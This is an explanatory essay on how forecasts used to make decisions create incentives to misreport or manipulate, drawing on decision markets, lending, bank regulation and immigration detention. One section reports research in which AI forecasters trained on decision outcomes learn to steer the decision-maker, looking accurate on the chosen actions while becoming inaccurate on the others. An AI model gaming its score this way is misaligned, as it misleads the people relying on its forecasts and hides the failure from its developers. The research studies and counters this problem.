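Othman and Sandholm proved that if a fixed rule turns each set of forecasts into one action, no payment can make honesty about every action strictly best. For example, a company might be choosing between A and B with advice from two experts, Ann and Ben. Both give A a 50% chance of success, but Ann gives B 25% and Ben gives it 20%. The company takes A whether it hears "50 and 25" or "50 and 20". Since Ann and Ben agree about A, each report has the same expected payment for Ann as for Ben. Honesty therefore can't be strictly best for both of them,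 because each expert's honest report would need a higher expected payment than the other's. Any deterministic rule allows a pair like this, because it sorts infinitely many possible forecasts into a few actions.

The company would still make good decisions if the expert had a strict incentive to be honest about the action the company takes and no reward for lying about the others. Othman and Sandholm also proved that a company can't get even this weaker guarantee from a single expert if it always takes the best-looking action and its payment treats success and failure alike. It has to choose actions differently, pay for success as well as accuracy, or ask more than one forecaster.

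### Leaving some of the choice to chance

The same problem arises in a decision market, where traders forecast the result of each possible action and the prices guide the choice. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such markets in 1999, with a rule that cancels all trades on actions that aren't taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader could exploit that rule.

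A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever the market rates as more likely to make a profit. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. A forecast's score is 1 minus twice the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where a profit counts as 1 and no profit as 0. The market pays the trader the difference between her forecast's score and the previous forecast's score.

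If the forecaster tells the truth, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she left the wind forecast unchanged. If she corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company invests in solar. Her correction reduces the solar forecast's expected squared gap from 1/3 to 2/9. The market doubles this improvement of 1/9, so she earns 2/9 by lying. The company gets a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

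Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every action some chance of being taken, and to divide each payment by that chance. Suppose the company follows the forecasts 90% of the time and takes the other action 10% of the time. An honest trader's solar forecast now has a 10% chance of being tested, for ten times the usual payment, so she expects to earn 2/9. The liar also expects 2/9 from solar. But 10% of the time the company invests in wind, and she must pay ten times the usual penalty for having made the wind forecast worse. This costs her 0.32 on average, so she loses about 0.10 overall by lying.

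The company is like a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question only if she might grade any of them and gives more weight to those she rarely picks. Chen and colleagues proved that traders in a market lack a strict incentive to be honest about every action unless each one has some chance of being chosen. The company may set these chances after seeing the final forecasts, as long as it uses the same chances to choose an action and to calculate payments. The proof covers traders who think only about the payment for their current forecast. Someone who can trade repeatedly may still gain by misleading the others first and correcting them later.

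The drawback is that the company must sometimes do what it believes is worse. It can cut the chance of this to 1%, but then it multiplies the payments by 100. In the solar example, the trader would win or lose about 67 each time the company tested her forecast, instead of 0.67. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) warns of large worst-case losses for whoever runs the market. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that would pass this risk to someone else.

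Insurance doesn't help with the ethical problem that a hospital would have to leave some high-risk patients untreated on purpose. People may also doubt that the hospital would do this, and the incentive for honesty depends on their believing it would.

The remedy has worked where the stakes were low. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on whether 41 published experiments would hold up when repeated. The researchers promised to repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the other 17. Each of those 17 had a 2 in 17 chance of selection, so the researchers multiplied payments on the two chosen by 8.5.

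Ten of the 12 studies with the highest prices held up when repeated, compared with four of the 12 with the lowest. The sample is small, and the evidence is only "suggestive" by the strict standard the researchers set in advance. Random choice was also easy to justify here, because repeating the wrong study wastes some money but harms nobody.

Wang and Pfeiffer suggest a way to avoid random choices. Suppose a company deciding between two products has done its own market research and keeps the results secret. It asks experts to forecast what the research found, pays them for accuracy, and uses their forecasts to pick a product. The payments don't depend on which product it picks, so it can always pick the one that looks better. In simulations, artificial agents trained this way did about as well as a calculation that used all their information at once. For this to work, the research has to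 be informative about each product's success and independent of what the experts know, and the experts have to trust the company to report it truthfully.

### Giving the forecaster a stake in the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer instead let the expert share in the company's success. Suppose she can buy shares from the company that each pay $1 if the action she recommends succeeds. The first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. If she recommends A, which has a 50% chance of success, she buys 50 shares for $12.75 and expects to receive $25, a profit of $12.25. If she recommends B, which has a 25% chance, she buys 25 shares for $3.25 and expects to receive $6.25, a profit of $3. She therefore recommends A, and the company can infer A's chance of success from the number of shares she buys.

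They proved that every payment that rewards both a good recommendation and an honest forecast works in essentially this way, by giving or selling the expert a stake. Through such payments, the company can learn how valuable she expects the recommended action to be, but it can't reward her for accuracy about anything else, such as how widely the results might vary. Boeken and colleagues partly overcame this limit. If the company knows that the best action beats every other by some minimum amount, it can add an accuracy bonus too small to tempt the expert to recommend a worse action.

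If the company consults several experts, it must not let any of them bet against its project, because someone who profits from failure would want the company to take the worse action. This is a serious restriction, since ordinary markets rely on people betting against prices they think are too high.

A stake also requires the institution to measure success. This is easy for a company that wants profit. A court that paid a software company this way would first have to put a price on a missed court date and on a night in jail.

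Other experts already have a stake in the decision that gives them a reason to misreport. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast chance of rain is too high, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, and so has a reason to overstate the chance of rain. This incentive remains even though the mayor can check every forecast, since she will see whether it rains wherever she holds the ceremony.

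Suppose the mayor's limit is 30%, the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 20%, and a booking is worth 0.05 to him on the scale of the Brier score. Reporting 30% instead of 20% adds only 0.01 to his expected penalty, so he lies. Boutilier proposes paying him the usual score minus whatever he gains from the decision. If the mayor deducts 0.05 whenever she books the hall, he has no reason to lie.

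The mayor would have to know how much the booking is worth to the forecaster. If she deducts 0.04, he still gains 0.01 from a booking and will exaggerate whenever he believes the chance is between 20% and 30%. His forecasts outside that range remain honest. Boutilier proved general limits on how far an expert will misreport and how much the decision-maker can lose. An institution that only roughly knows its forecaster's interests should therefore worry most about cases near its threshold.

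### Training AI forecasters

These problems can arise even if an AI model has no desire for money, because training adjusts the model so that its outputs score better, which gives the score the same role as a payment. A proper scoring rule rewards only accuracy when the scores come from old records, since the model's forecasts can't have affected those outcomes. But if the forecasts influenced the decisions that the scores come from, training can also reward the model for steering those decisions.

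Hudson describes several ways this could happen without anyone intending it. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Competition could have a similar effect if, for example, hospitals keep renewing contracts with whichever company's model has the best record on the treatments the hospitals chose. A model trained only on old records might also behave differently once its forecasts can change what happens.

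To test this, Hudson trained small models in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training took account of each forecast's effect on the decision. The models became very accurate about the actions the simulated decision-maker took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decisions stopped improving. A developer who looked only at accuracy on the chosen actions would have thought training was going well.

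Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each on how much better it does than the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action, because this makes the task equally easy for every forecaster. The decision-maker also believes the more favourable forecast for each action. In Othman and Sandholm's example, if one forecaster reports 20% for A and the other reports the true 50%, the decision-maker still takes A. The first forecaster's Brier score is then worse by (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09 on average. If both report 20%, either can gain 0.09 by reporting 50% instead. A forecaster doesn't gain by exaggerating either, because the decision-maker acts on the exaggerated forecast and so tests it.

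Hudson proved that under this arrangement the decision-maker always takes the best action and the forecasters are honest about it. He also proved that no other scoring rule that treats outcomes alike can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident. In the artificial setting, models trained this way stayed accurate across all the actions and led to better decisions. The training also reduced steering in models that had already learned to steer.

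The proof makes the large assumption that all the forecasters know the same things. Suppose one forecaster knows that solar has a 1/3 chance of profit, while the other still believes the chance is 2/3, and both give wind a 2/5 chance. The company believes the more favourable forecast and invests in solar. The better-informed forecaster wins the contest, but the company makes the worse investment. The assumption is more plausible for two copies of one model than for products from rival companies. Hudson partly relaxed the assumption in experiments by making one model produce two differing forecasts, and the method still worked.

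Models with different information can also learn from the randomised scores that Chen and colleagues recommend. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) found in simulations that several agents, each with part of the information, trained as efficiently as one agent with all of it.

### How overrides change the incentives

An institution that won't choose at random may still get some unpredictability from its staff. If judges sometimes release defendants against the recommendation, the outcomes test forecasts that would go untested under a binding rule. This unpredictability weakens a forecaster's incentive to steer decisions, even if the payments stay the same. Suppose the company in Othman and Sandholm's example follows the expert half the time and otherwise tosses a coin. Reporting 24% for A to steer the company towards B then cuts her expected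 Brier penalty from 0.234 to 0.220, compared with a cut from 0.25 to about 0.19 when the company always follows her.

The institution would have to divide each payment by the chance of the action to remove the temptation to lie entirely, and officials rarely know how likely they are to override a forecast. Suppose the energy company pays its traders as if managers depart from the forecasts 10% of the time, but they really do so 2% of the time. The honest trader now expects 0.04 and the liar 0.18. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can estimate such chances without bias.

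A worse problem is that overrides aren't random. In the earlier example, the doctor withheld treatment only from patients she saw walking about, whose risk was 20% instead of the average 40%. Suppose the hospital asks a forecaster for the risk without treatment and scores the answer on the patients who go untreated. The forecaster scores best by saying 20%. That is an honest forecast for the patients this doctor leaves untreated. But if the hospital applied its 25% threshold to that number, it would treat nobody.

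A binding rule prevents this, but it also removes the unpredictability that gave the forecaster a reason to tell the truth about the other action. An institution can keep both advantages only if it departs from the forecast at random, at a rate it chooses.

### Futarchy and the dispute over causation

Hanson's most ambitious proposal, futarchy, would use decision markets to govern. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a policy would become law if traders expected welfare to be higher with it than without it. Traders would place separate bets on what welfare would be if the policy passed and if it failed. If the policy passed, the market would refund the bets that assumed it would fail, and vice versa.

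People already try to get this kind of advice from ordinary betting markets. *Marginal Revolution's From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) looked at how a party's odds of winning an election moved when news made its candidate, Platner, seem more likely to drop out. It estimated that he was lowering the party's chances by about 10 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the news affected those chances mainly by changing his odds of dropping out. The assumption wouldn't be needed if traders could bet directly on the result with and without him.

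Critics have argued since at least 2015 that even direct bets can mislead. The blogger Dynomight revived the argument in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025). Traders forecast what will happen in the cases where someone takes an action, which can differ from what the action causes. For example, traders might expect a company's shares to be worth less if its board fires the chief executive, because boards tend to fire people when they have discovered something terrible. Dynomight argues that the problem remains even if the board promises to follow the prices.

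His example uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it is heads. When the market closes, the organisers flip the coin with the higher price and pay $1 per contract if it lands heads. Holders of contracts on the other coin get their money back. A is the better choice, but if traders might learn which way B lands before the market closes, B's contracts are worth more. If they learn that B always lands tails, its price collapses, the organisers flip A, and B's buyers get a refund.

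Suppose the market is equally likely to close before or after traders learn which way B always lands. The organisers then flip B in 79.5% of cases, made up of the 50% where the market closes first and the 29.5% where traders learn that B always lands heads. B is flipped and lands heads in 59% of all cases, so a contract on it is worth 59/79.5, or 74 cents, compared with 60 cents for A. If the market closes first, the organisers therefore flip B, even though it is less likely than A to land heads. By the same arithmetic, a trick coin with only a 45% chance of always landing heads would trade at 62 cents and still beat A.

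Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts would make traders always bid what they believe. The proof resembles the one about Ann and Ben. Two traders who disagree only about what would happen in cases where the organisers cancel the bets have no reason to bid different amounts.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that these prices are biased but thinks the problem is avoidable, because it arises only when new information appears after traders set a price and the decision is based on it. He would announce decisions just before making them, so that traders needn't worry about later news, and let people with inside information trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a new market each time it could be made, with "wait" as one of the options. The price of B would then reflect what happens if the organisers flip it now.

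Someone ran a version of the coin market with real traders, who learned the truth about B a day before the close. Until then, B traded far above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but he acknowledged that the prices were right by the close. He added that the bias would last until the end if the market might close on any day, before or after the truth came out.

Hanson also proposes making some choices at random. *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, suggests rolling two dice before a decision and letting a coin toss settle it if both show one. Traders could bet on what would happen in those cases, where the choice can't reflect anyone's hidden knowledge.

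Hanson and Dynomight agree about the coins but disagree about how often real decisions resemble them. A company that chooses between two factories on a fixed date, with its studies open to traders, comes close to Hanson's conditions. A board that may fire its chief executive on any day, because of something it learned the night before, is far from meeting them. Binding the board's decision to the market prices helps, because its private information can then affect the decision only through those prices. Hanson himself warned in 2013 that advisory markets can be seriously distorted when decision-makers know things that traders don't.

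AI forecasters can give misleading answers for the same reason. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, describes asking Claude Opus 5 for the chance that AI would cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model's forecast was 62% if the US passed a law pausing the training of the most advanced models, and 8% if it didn't. Its explanation was that Congress would pass such a law only after a major shock, which would itself make the damage likely. A legislator who read only the two numbers might conclude that a pause was dangerous.

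FutureSearch now tells its forecaster to imagine being in the room with someone who will decide soon, and to forecast the outcome of each option separately. This should discourage the model from guessing at the reasons for the decision. The company limits the method to cases where a specific person or group is deciding, has supplied the relevant facts and can't easily reverse the decision. The company says the method is based on practice rather than theory, and the method didn't fix the example about the pause. A good record on ordinary questions can't confirm that the method works, because nobody sees the result of the option not taken.

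### Organisations that let markets decide

Cryptocurrency projects are the main users of binding decision markets. Since November 2023 a group called MetaDAO has run these markets on the Solana blockchain for organisations that would otherwise have their members vote on proposals. Traders buy and sell an organisation's tokens, which work somewhat like shares, in one market on condition that a proposal passes and in another on condition that it fails. According to Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, the proposal passes if the average price in the first market stays about 3% above that in the second. Averaging over time makes the result depend less on the last few trades.

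MetaDAO had run 62 of these markets for nine organisations by about spring 2025, according to Coinlive. Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* describes adoption as limited. It reports that Sanctum, a financial start-up, was the first Solana project to use the markets for all its governance, and that Sanctum's first market drew more than 200 trades in three hours.

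These markets have some of the features recommended in the theory. The goal is easy to measure, and traders who own tokens gain when the organisation does well, as Oesterheld and Conitzer's experts do. But the rule is deterministic, so the organisations never try a proposal that the market rejects and can't learn whether the traders were right about it. The number of markets is also weak evidence on whether members would have chosen worse by voting.

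*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that people can design proposals that raise the market price conditional on passing without making the organisation more valuable. It concludes that human reviewers need to screen proposals before traders see them. The reviewers would have some of the discretion that futarchy is supposed to remove.

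## Whether binding forecasts are easier to manipulate: evidence from finance

People other than forecasters can also gain by distorting a forecast. Borrowers want loans, loan officers want bonuses, and banks want looser rules. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a credit score of at least 600, and an applicant scores 595. She could get the loan if someone understated her debts in the model's inputs, if the bank switched to a model that gave debt less weight, or if managers lowered the cutoff to 590. If the bank allowed overrides, she could also get it by persuading the person who grants them. A binding forecast removes only this last route, and it makes the others more valuable because nobody can review the case afterwards and refuse the loan.

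### What a few points are worth

Suppose a loan officer at this bank earns €200 for every loan she makes, and each point she fakes on an applicant's score costs her €4 in effort and risk of discovery. For the applicant at 595, five false points cost her €20 and earn her €200. False points earn her nothing for an applicant at 650, who gets the loan anyway. An applicant at 500 would need 100 false points, which would cost her €400. The officer therefore gains by cheating only for applicants less than 50 points short of the cutoff.

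Now suppose the score is advisory, and the chance that a manager approves the loan rises steadily from 0% at 550 to 100% at 650. Each false point adds only €2 to the officer's expected earnings but still costs €4, so she reports honestly.

A gradual response doesn't always have this effect. If the manager's chance of approving an applicant rises from zero at a score of 580 to 100% at 620, each false point is worth €5 to the officer. The officer will then cheat for everyone in that range, including applicants above 600 who needed no help under the sharp cutoff. An advisory score is harder to game only if small differences in the score change its readers' decisions only slightly.

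### Loan officers who re-entered the data

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) uses data on 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. Software rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 and automatically rejected anyone rated worse than a binding cutoff. Loan officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the applicant's data and request a new rating.

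They had a financial incentive to do so. Their bonus could reach 25% of their salary and depended on how much they lent and on what terms, not on whether borrowers repaid. The fee for a successful loan was about 20 times the extra fee for improving a rating by one notch, so a one-notch improvement was worth far more at the cutoff than anywhere else.

In May 2009, for example, an officer entered an application for a €4,000 loan from someone with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The application was rated 12 and needed an 11 to pass. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which brought the rating to 11. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail again, changed them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

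In January 2009, worried about the financial crisis, the bank tightened its cutoff from 14 to 11 but did not change its officers' sales targets. This let Berg and colleagues check whether the re-entries moved with the cutoff.

| | Cutoff of 14 (May–December 2008) | Cutoff of 11 (January 2009–June 2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Average entries when the first rating just passed | 2.09 | 1.93 |
| Average entries when the first rating just failed | 3.23 | 2.76 |
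| Defaults among loans at the cutoff, one or two entries | 7.09% | 7.83% |
| Defaults among loans at the cutoff, more than two entries | 12.15% | 10.11% |

The jump in re-entries moved when the cutoff did, so it had little to do with what applicants at any one rating were like. If officers had only been correcting honest mistakes, loans with many entries should have been no riskier than others with the same final rating, but at the cutoff they defaulted much more often within a year. Further from the cutoff, the number of entries made no significant difference to defaults. An applicant's first rating also predicted default, while the improvement the officer later obtained did not.

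Defaults were higher when officers had reduced an applicant's recorded debts or living costs. An officer can do this by omitting items, whereas adding income or savings would require a supporting document. According to a later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the incentives behind this manipulation cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

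The bank's official systems kept only the last entry for each application. An auditor using them would have seen a borrower with a rating of 11 and a loan that the rules allowed. The researchers found the earlier attempts in a separate risk-management system, and most officers didn't know it stored them.

The study had no group of officers who could override the cutoff, so it can't show that discretion would have produced better loans, and there is reason to doubt that it would have. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) examined an experiment in which a lender switched officers who had real influence over approvals from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. They made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%. Paying for volume damages lending under either arrangement, but with the binding cutoff at the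 European bank, the damage came through the data officers entered rather than through their judgment.

### Lending around a score of 620

A cutoff can also make a score less useful even when nobody falsifies the score. US mortgage lenders rely on the FICO score, which summarises a borrower's credit history. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, warned in 1990s guidelines against lending to people who scored below 620. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) argue that private investors adopted the same cutoff when they bought mortgages. A lender could then sell a loan more easily if the borrower scored 621 than if the borrower scored 619.

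Researchers studied more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little paperwork about the borrower's finances, investors bought more than twice as many loans to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as to borrowers just below. Borrowers just above 620 should have been very slightly safer, but their default rate within two years was about 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than that of borrowers just below, when the average was 5%.

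Keys and colleagues attribute this to differences in lenders' effort. A lender who expects to keep a loan will ask whether the borrower's job is secure, but one who expects to sell it has less reason to ask, because the buyer sees the score and never hears about the job. Borrowers probably weren't manipulating their scores, since raising one usually takes three to six months. When New Jersey and Georgia passed laws that made these loans harder to sell, the differences at 620 shrank, and they returned soon after the states repealed the laws. For loans with full paperwork, where the line was at 600, default rates did not differ significantly between the two sides.

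Other economists dispute the role of investors. *Securitization and moral hazard* traces the cutoffs to guidelines written for lenders, and reports that lenders changed their checks at these scores even where loans above the cutoff were no easier to sell. According to Bubb and Kaufman (2011), Keys and colleagues replied that their critics had wrongly pooled loans sold to private investors with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) further supports the original explanation, finding that lenders' decisions on subprime loans with little paperwork depended on how often and how quickly they could sell such loans.

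The two sides disagree about why lenders treated 620 as special, but they agree that lenders screened borrowers differently on either side of it. The cutoff was only a rule of thumb, which lenders could and did ignore. A formally advisory score can therefore have the same weakness as a binding one if enough people organise their work around the same number.

### Default models that stopped working

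When lenders stop checking what a score leaves out, the default rate among borrowers with that score changes. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score. Eighty have secure jobs and a 5% chance of default, and 20 are about to lose their jobs and have a 30% chance. A lender that asks about work turns the 20 away, so its records show a 5% default rate for this score, and a model fitted to those records forecasts 5%. If lenders then rely on the model and stop asking, all 100 applicants get loans and ten default. The forecast is now half the actual rate, although the applicants haven't changed and nobody has lied.

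Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, found this pattern in US subprime mortgages, which are loans to riskier borrowers. Credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 but almost 50% by 2006, which suggests that lenders were using little else. Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997–2000, when lenders sold relatively few, and used it to predict defaults on later loans. It predicted too few, and the error grew as lenders sold a larger share of their loans. The errors were larger for borrowers with low scores and small deposits, where a conversation would have told the lender most, and smaller for loans with full paperwork.

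Falling house prices also caused defaults that the model could not have predicted. When Rajan and colleagues accounted for house prices, about half of the error remained. Models of mortgage default have failed even in periods when private investors bought hardly any loans, so careless screening can't be the whole explanation.

Retraining would eventually correct the forecast in the example to 10%, but only after the bad loans had defaulted. It would also raise the forecast for the 80 people with secure jobs, who might then have to pay more or go without a loan. The bank would do better to start asking applicants about their work again.

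### Banks that forecast their own risk

Bank regulators have relied on default forecasts made by the banks themselves, which had an obvious reason to underestimate the risk. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Banks usually prefer to hold less of it. Before 2007, the rules sorted loans into broad categories with one requirement for each, so a loan to a very safe company required as much capital as a loan to a shaky one. An international agreement called Basel II let banks use their own models instead. A bank forecast each borrower's chance of default within a year, and a formula turned the forecast into a capital requirement. Once supervisors had approved a model, its forecasts were binding on the bank.

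Colliard (2015) argues that this kind of outside use affects which models banks choose and how they run them. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, tested the idea in Germany, where supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time. For several years, a bank's forecasts therefore determined its capital requirements for some loans but not for others. Sometimes two banks had lent to the same company, one under each system, so both were forecasting the same event.

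For the same company in the same year, the forecasts were 22–29% lower when they determined capital. At a typical forecast, this cut the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%. Losses on the loans with the lower forecasts were similar or higher. Interest rates on those loans were also similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew the risk when they set the rates. The forecasts were furthest below actual default rates where banks gained most from low forecasts, such as at banks short of capital. Behn and colleagues estimate that the required capital would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher if the formula had used actual default rates.

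The forecasts that most understated defaults were for loans that banks made after the reform. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its forecast did not change significantly, so the banks don't seem to have simply marked down their old forecasts. A supervisor who looked only for sudden revisions would have missed the problem.

This evidence bears on discretion as well as binding rules, because the formula fixed how much capital a given forecast required but left banks a great deal of choice in making the forecast. In one version of the system, banks estimated only the chance of default. In another, they also estimated how much they would lose in a default. Capital requirements tracked actual losses least well under the second version, which left more to the bank. A flat requirement for each category would be harder to manipulate, but it would again treat safe and risky companies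 alike. Basel III, the successor to Basel II, kept banks' own models and added some limits on them.

### Credit ratings written into law

Regulators have also made forecasts from private companies binding. A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA as the best grade. In 1936, US regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission began using ratings from approved agencies in its capital rules for brokers, and other regulators followed. A 2001 US rule required banks to hold $1.60 of capital for every $100 of mortgage securities rated AAA, and $8 for every $100 rated BBB.

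Each boundary between grades therefore worked like the cutoff at the European bank. The companies that created mortgage securities designed them to get as many AAA ratings as possible out of each package of mortgages. These companies usually paid for the ratings and could take their business to another agency. The agencies' models relied on recorded facts such as credit scores, while lenders were ceasing to check anything else. In November 2007, according to Rajan and colleagues, Standard & Poor's raised its model's predicted defaults for mortgages without paperwork by about 60%. By then, many banks owned securities that the agency had rated using its earlier predictions.

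The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform after the financial crisis, required federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. Investors could still use ratings. In 2012, bank regulators redefined an "investment grade" bond as one whose issuer has adequate capacity to meet its commitments and a low risk of default, and they told banks to do their own analysis. For the capital that banks hold against mortgage securities, regulators replaced ratings with a formula that uses data such as how many of the underlying borrowers are behind on their payments.

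Congress thus ended one binding use of credit ratings, and regulators replaced it with a bank's own judgment for some purposes and a binding formula for others. But a bank that wants to buy a high-yielding bond has a reason to judge it safe, and a company that designs securities can study a public formula as closely as it once studied the rating agencies' models. Many private contracts and Europe's bank capital rules still refer to ratings.

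### What US supervisors ask of AI models

US supervisors give banks a lot of advice about models but few firm requirements specific to AI. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their main guidance on models, which dated from 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says the new guidance covers testing, validation and monitoring. Examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The agencies left out generative AI and AI agents because the technology was changing so fast. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

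The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published in November, announced a separate framework to help examiners assess the AI that the April guidance had left out. The title uses a recent executive order's term for what most people call AI. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, and calls for stronger controls where a failure could do more harm, so a simple program that can move money may need closer supervision than a sophisticated one that only helps to draft documents. The OCC distinguishes a person who approves each output before the bank uses it from one who watches the system and can step in. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm summary, notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards, although banks' existing legal duties still apply to decisions they make with AI.

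The framework also suggests that banks consider the records AI systems generate, including prompts and logs. These could be very useful to an examiner looking for manipulation. At the European bank, only the discarded entries showed what the loan officers had done, and an employee could similarly try different descriptions of an applicant on a language model.

Other authorities want to do more. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general have asked Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach to AI agents (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

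### Pressure on people, and a tool that stopped recommending release

The case for binding forecasts looks stronger when the alternative is an official who may want to help friends, please a boss or protect a career. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, found that loan officers at a commercial bank held back bad news about borrowers when it reflected poorly on their own ability. Favours to friends are also hard to detect, because an officer who approves a friend's loan can say that she trusted his character, and the bank has no earlier set of figures to compare with her explanation.

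Whoever controls the software can also influence officials through an advisory forecast. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a risk assessment tool since the early 2010s to help officers decide whether to detain people facing deportation. Koulish and Evans (2022) write in *Punishing with Impunity* that the government introduced the tool to reduce detention by limiting it to people who might flee or were dangerous. The tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor.

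On 5 June 2017, ICE removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make. It also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine in ten cases. The department said the change brought the process into line with President Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018).

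Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after that date. The share of people whom ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers were allowed to disagree with the tool, and before the change they rejected well over half of its release recommendations. But they almost never rejected a recommendation to detain, and that hardly changed when the tool began to recommend detention for nearly everyone. When officers ordered release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them. Hausman suggests that officers may have followed the tool so closely because, unlike judges, they answer to supervisors.

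The right to override gave detainees little protection here, but a binding tool would have given them less, because the same edit would have ended release for everyone except the few whose cases went to a supervisor. A rule that ICE could not change quietly would have helped. ICE's leaders could have announced that they wanted to detain more people and defended that policy in public. Instead, they changed the software and so presented a policy decision as an assessment of each person's risk. Kentucky's legislature also used a recommendation to change how many people went free, but it did so through a public law.

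### Making forecasts harder to game

Institutions can hide their models, but secrecy is hard to defend when the stakes are high. The US Federal Reserve runs a yearly stress test, which estimates how much each large bank would lose in an imagined recession and helps to set the bank's capital requirement. For years it kept many details of its models private, partly to stop banks from arranging their holdings to suit the models. Banks objected that they couldn't challenge or plan for a requirement they couldn't see, and their trade groups sued in December 2024. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 on 30 September 2026 to invite public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years.

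A Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (2026), describes two criticisms of the Federal Reserve's decision to reform its stress test. Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against it, warned that it would significantly weaken the test and the banks' resilience. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, would stop using the test to set capital and have supervisors use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, which would make it an advisory forecast. Banks would then gain less from studying the model and more from winning over the supervisors who interpret it.

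Secrecy also fails if people can experiment. The loan officers at the European bank would have found a hidden cutoff within a few attempts, because the software told them at once whether each application had passed.

A random cutoff is harder to exploit. Suppose the bank with the usual cutoff of 600 instead draws a new one for each application at random between 550 and 650, with every value equally likely. A false point now adds €2 to the loan officer's expected earnings and costs her €4, so she has no reason to cheat. However, the bank also lends to 10% of applicants who score 560 and turns down 10% of those who score 640. The bank must also draw only one cutoff per application. If the software drew a new one at every attempt, an officer could enter the true data for an applicant at 560 seven times and have a better than even chance of approval.

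The bank could instead rely on facts that its staff can't easily change. Officers at the European bank re-entered data less often for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on their account history. But a model that relied mainly on such facts would have little information about new customers, and it might leave out debts, which help to predict default, because staff can understate them. The evidence from the 620 line also suggests that when a score is hard to fake, lenders may neglect whatever it leaves out.

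Another approach is to expect manipulation and correct for it. In the example with a fixed cutoff of 600, officers gain by adding up to 50 points, so the bank could raise the cutoff to 650. If every officer cheats whenever they gain by it, the bank will lend to exactly the people whose true scores are at least 600. But the bank will also reject all of an honest officer's applicants who score from 600 to 649, which punishes them for her honesty and gives her a reason to start cheating.

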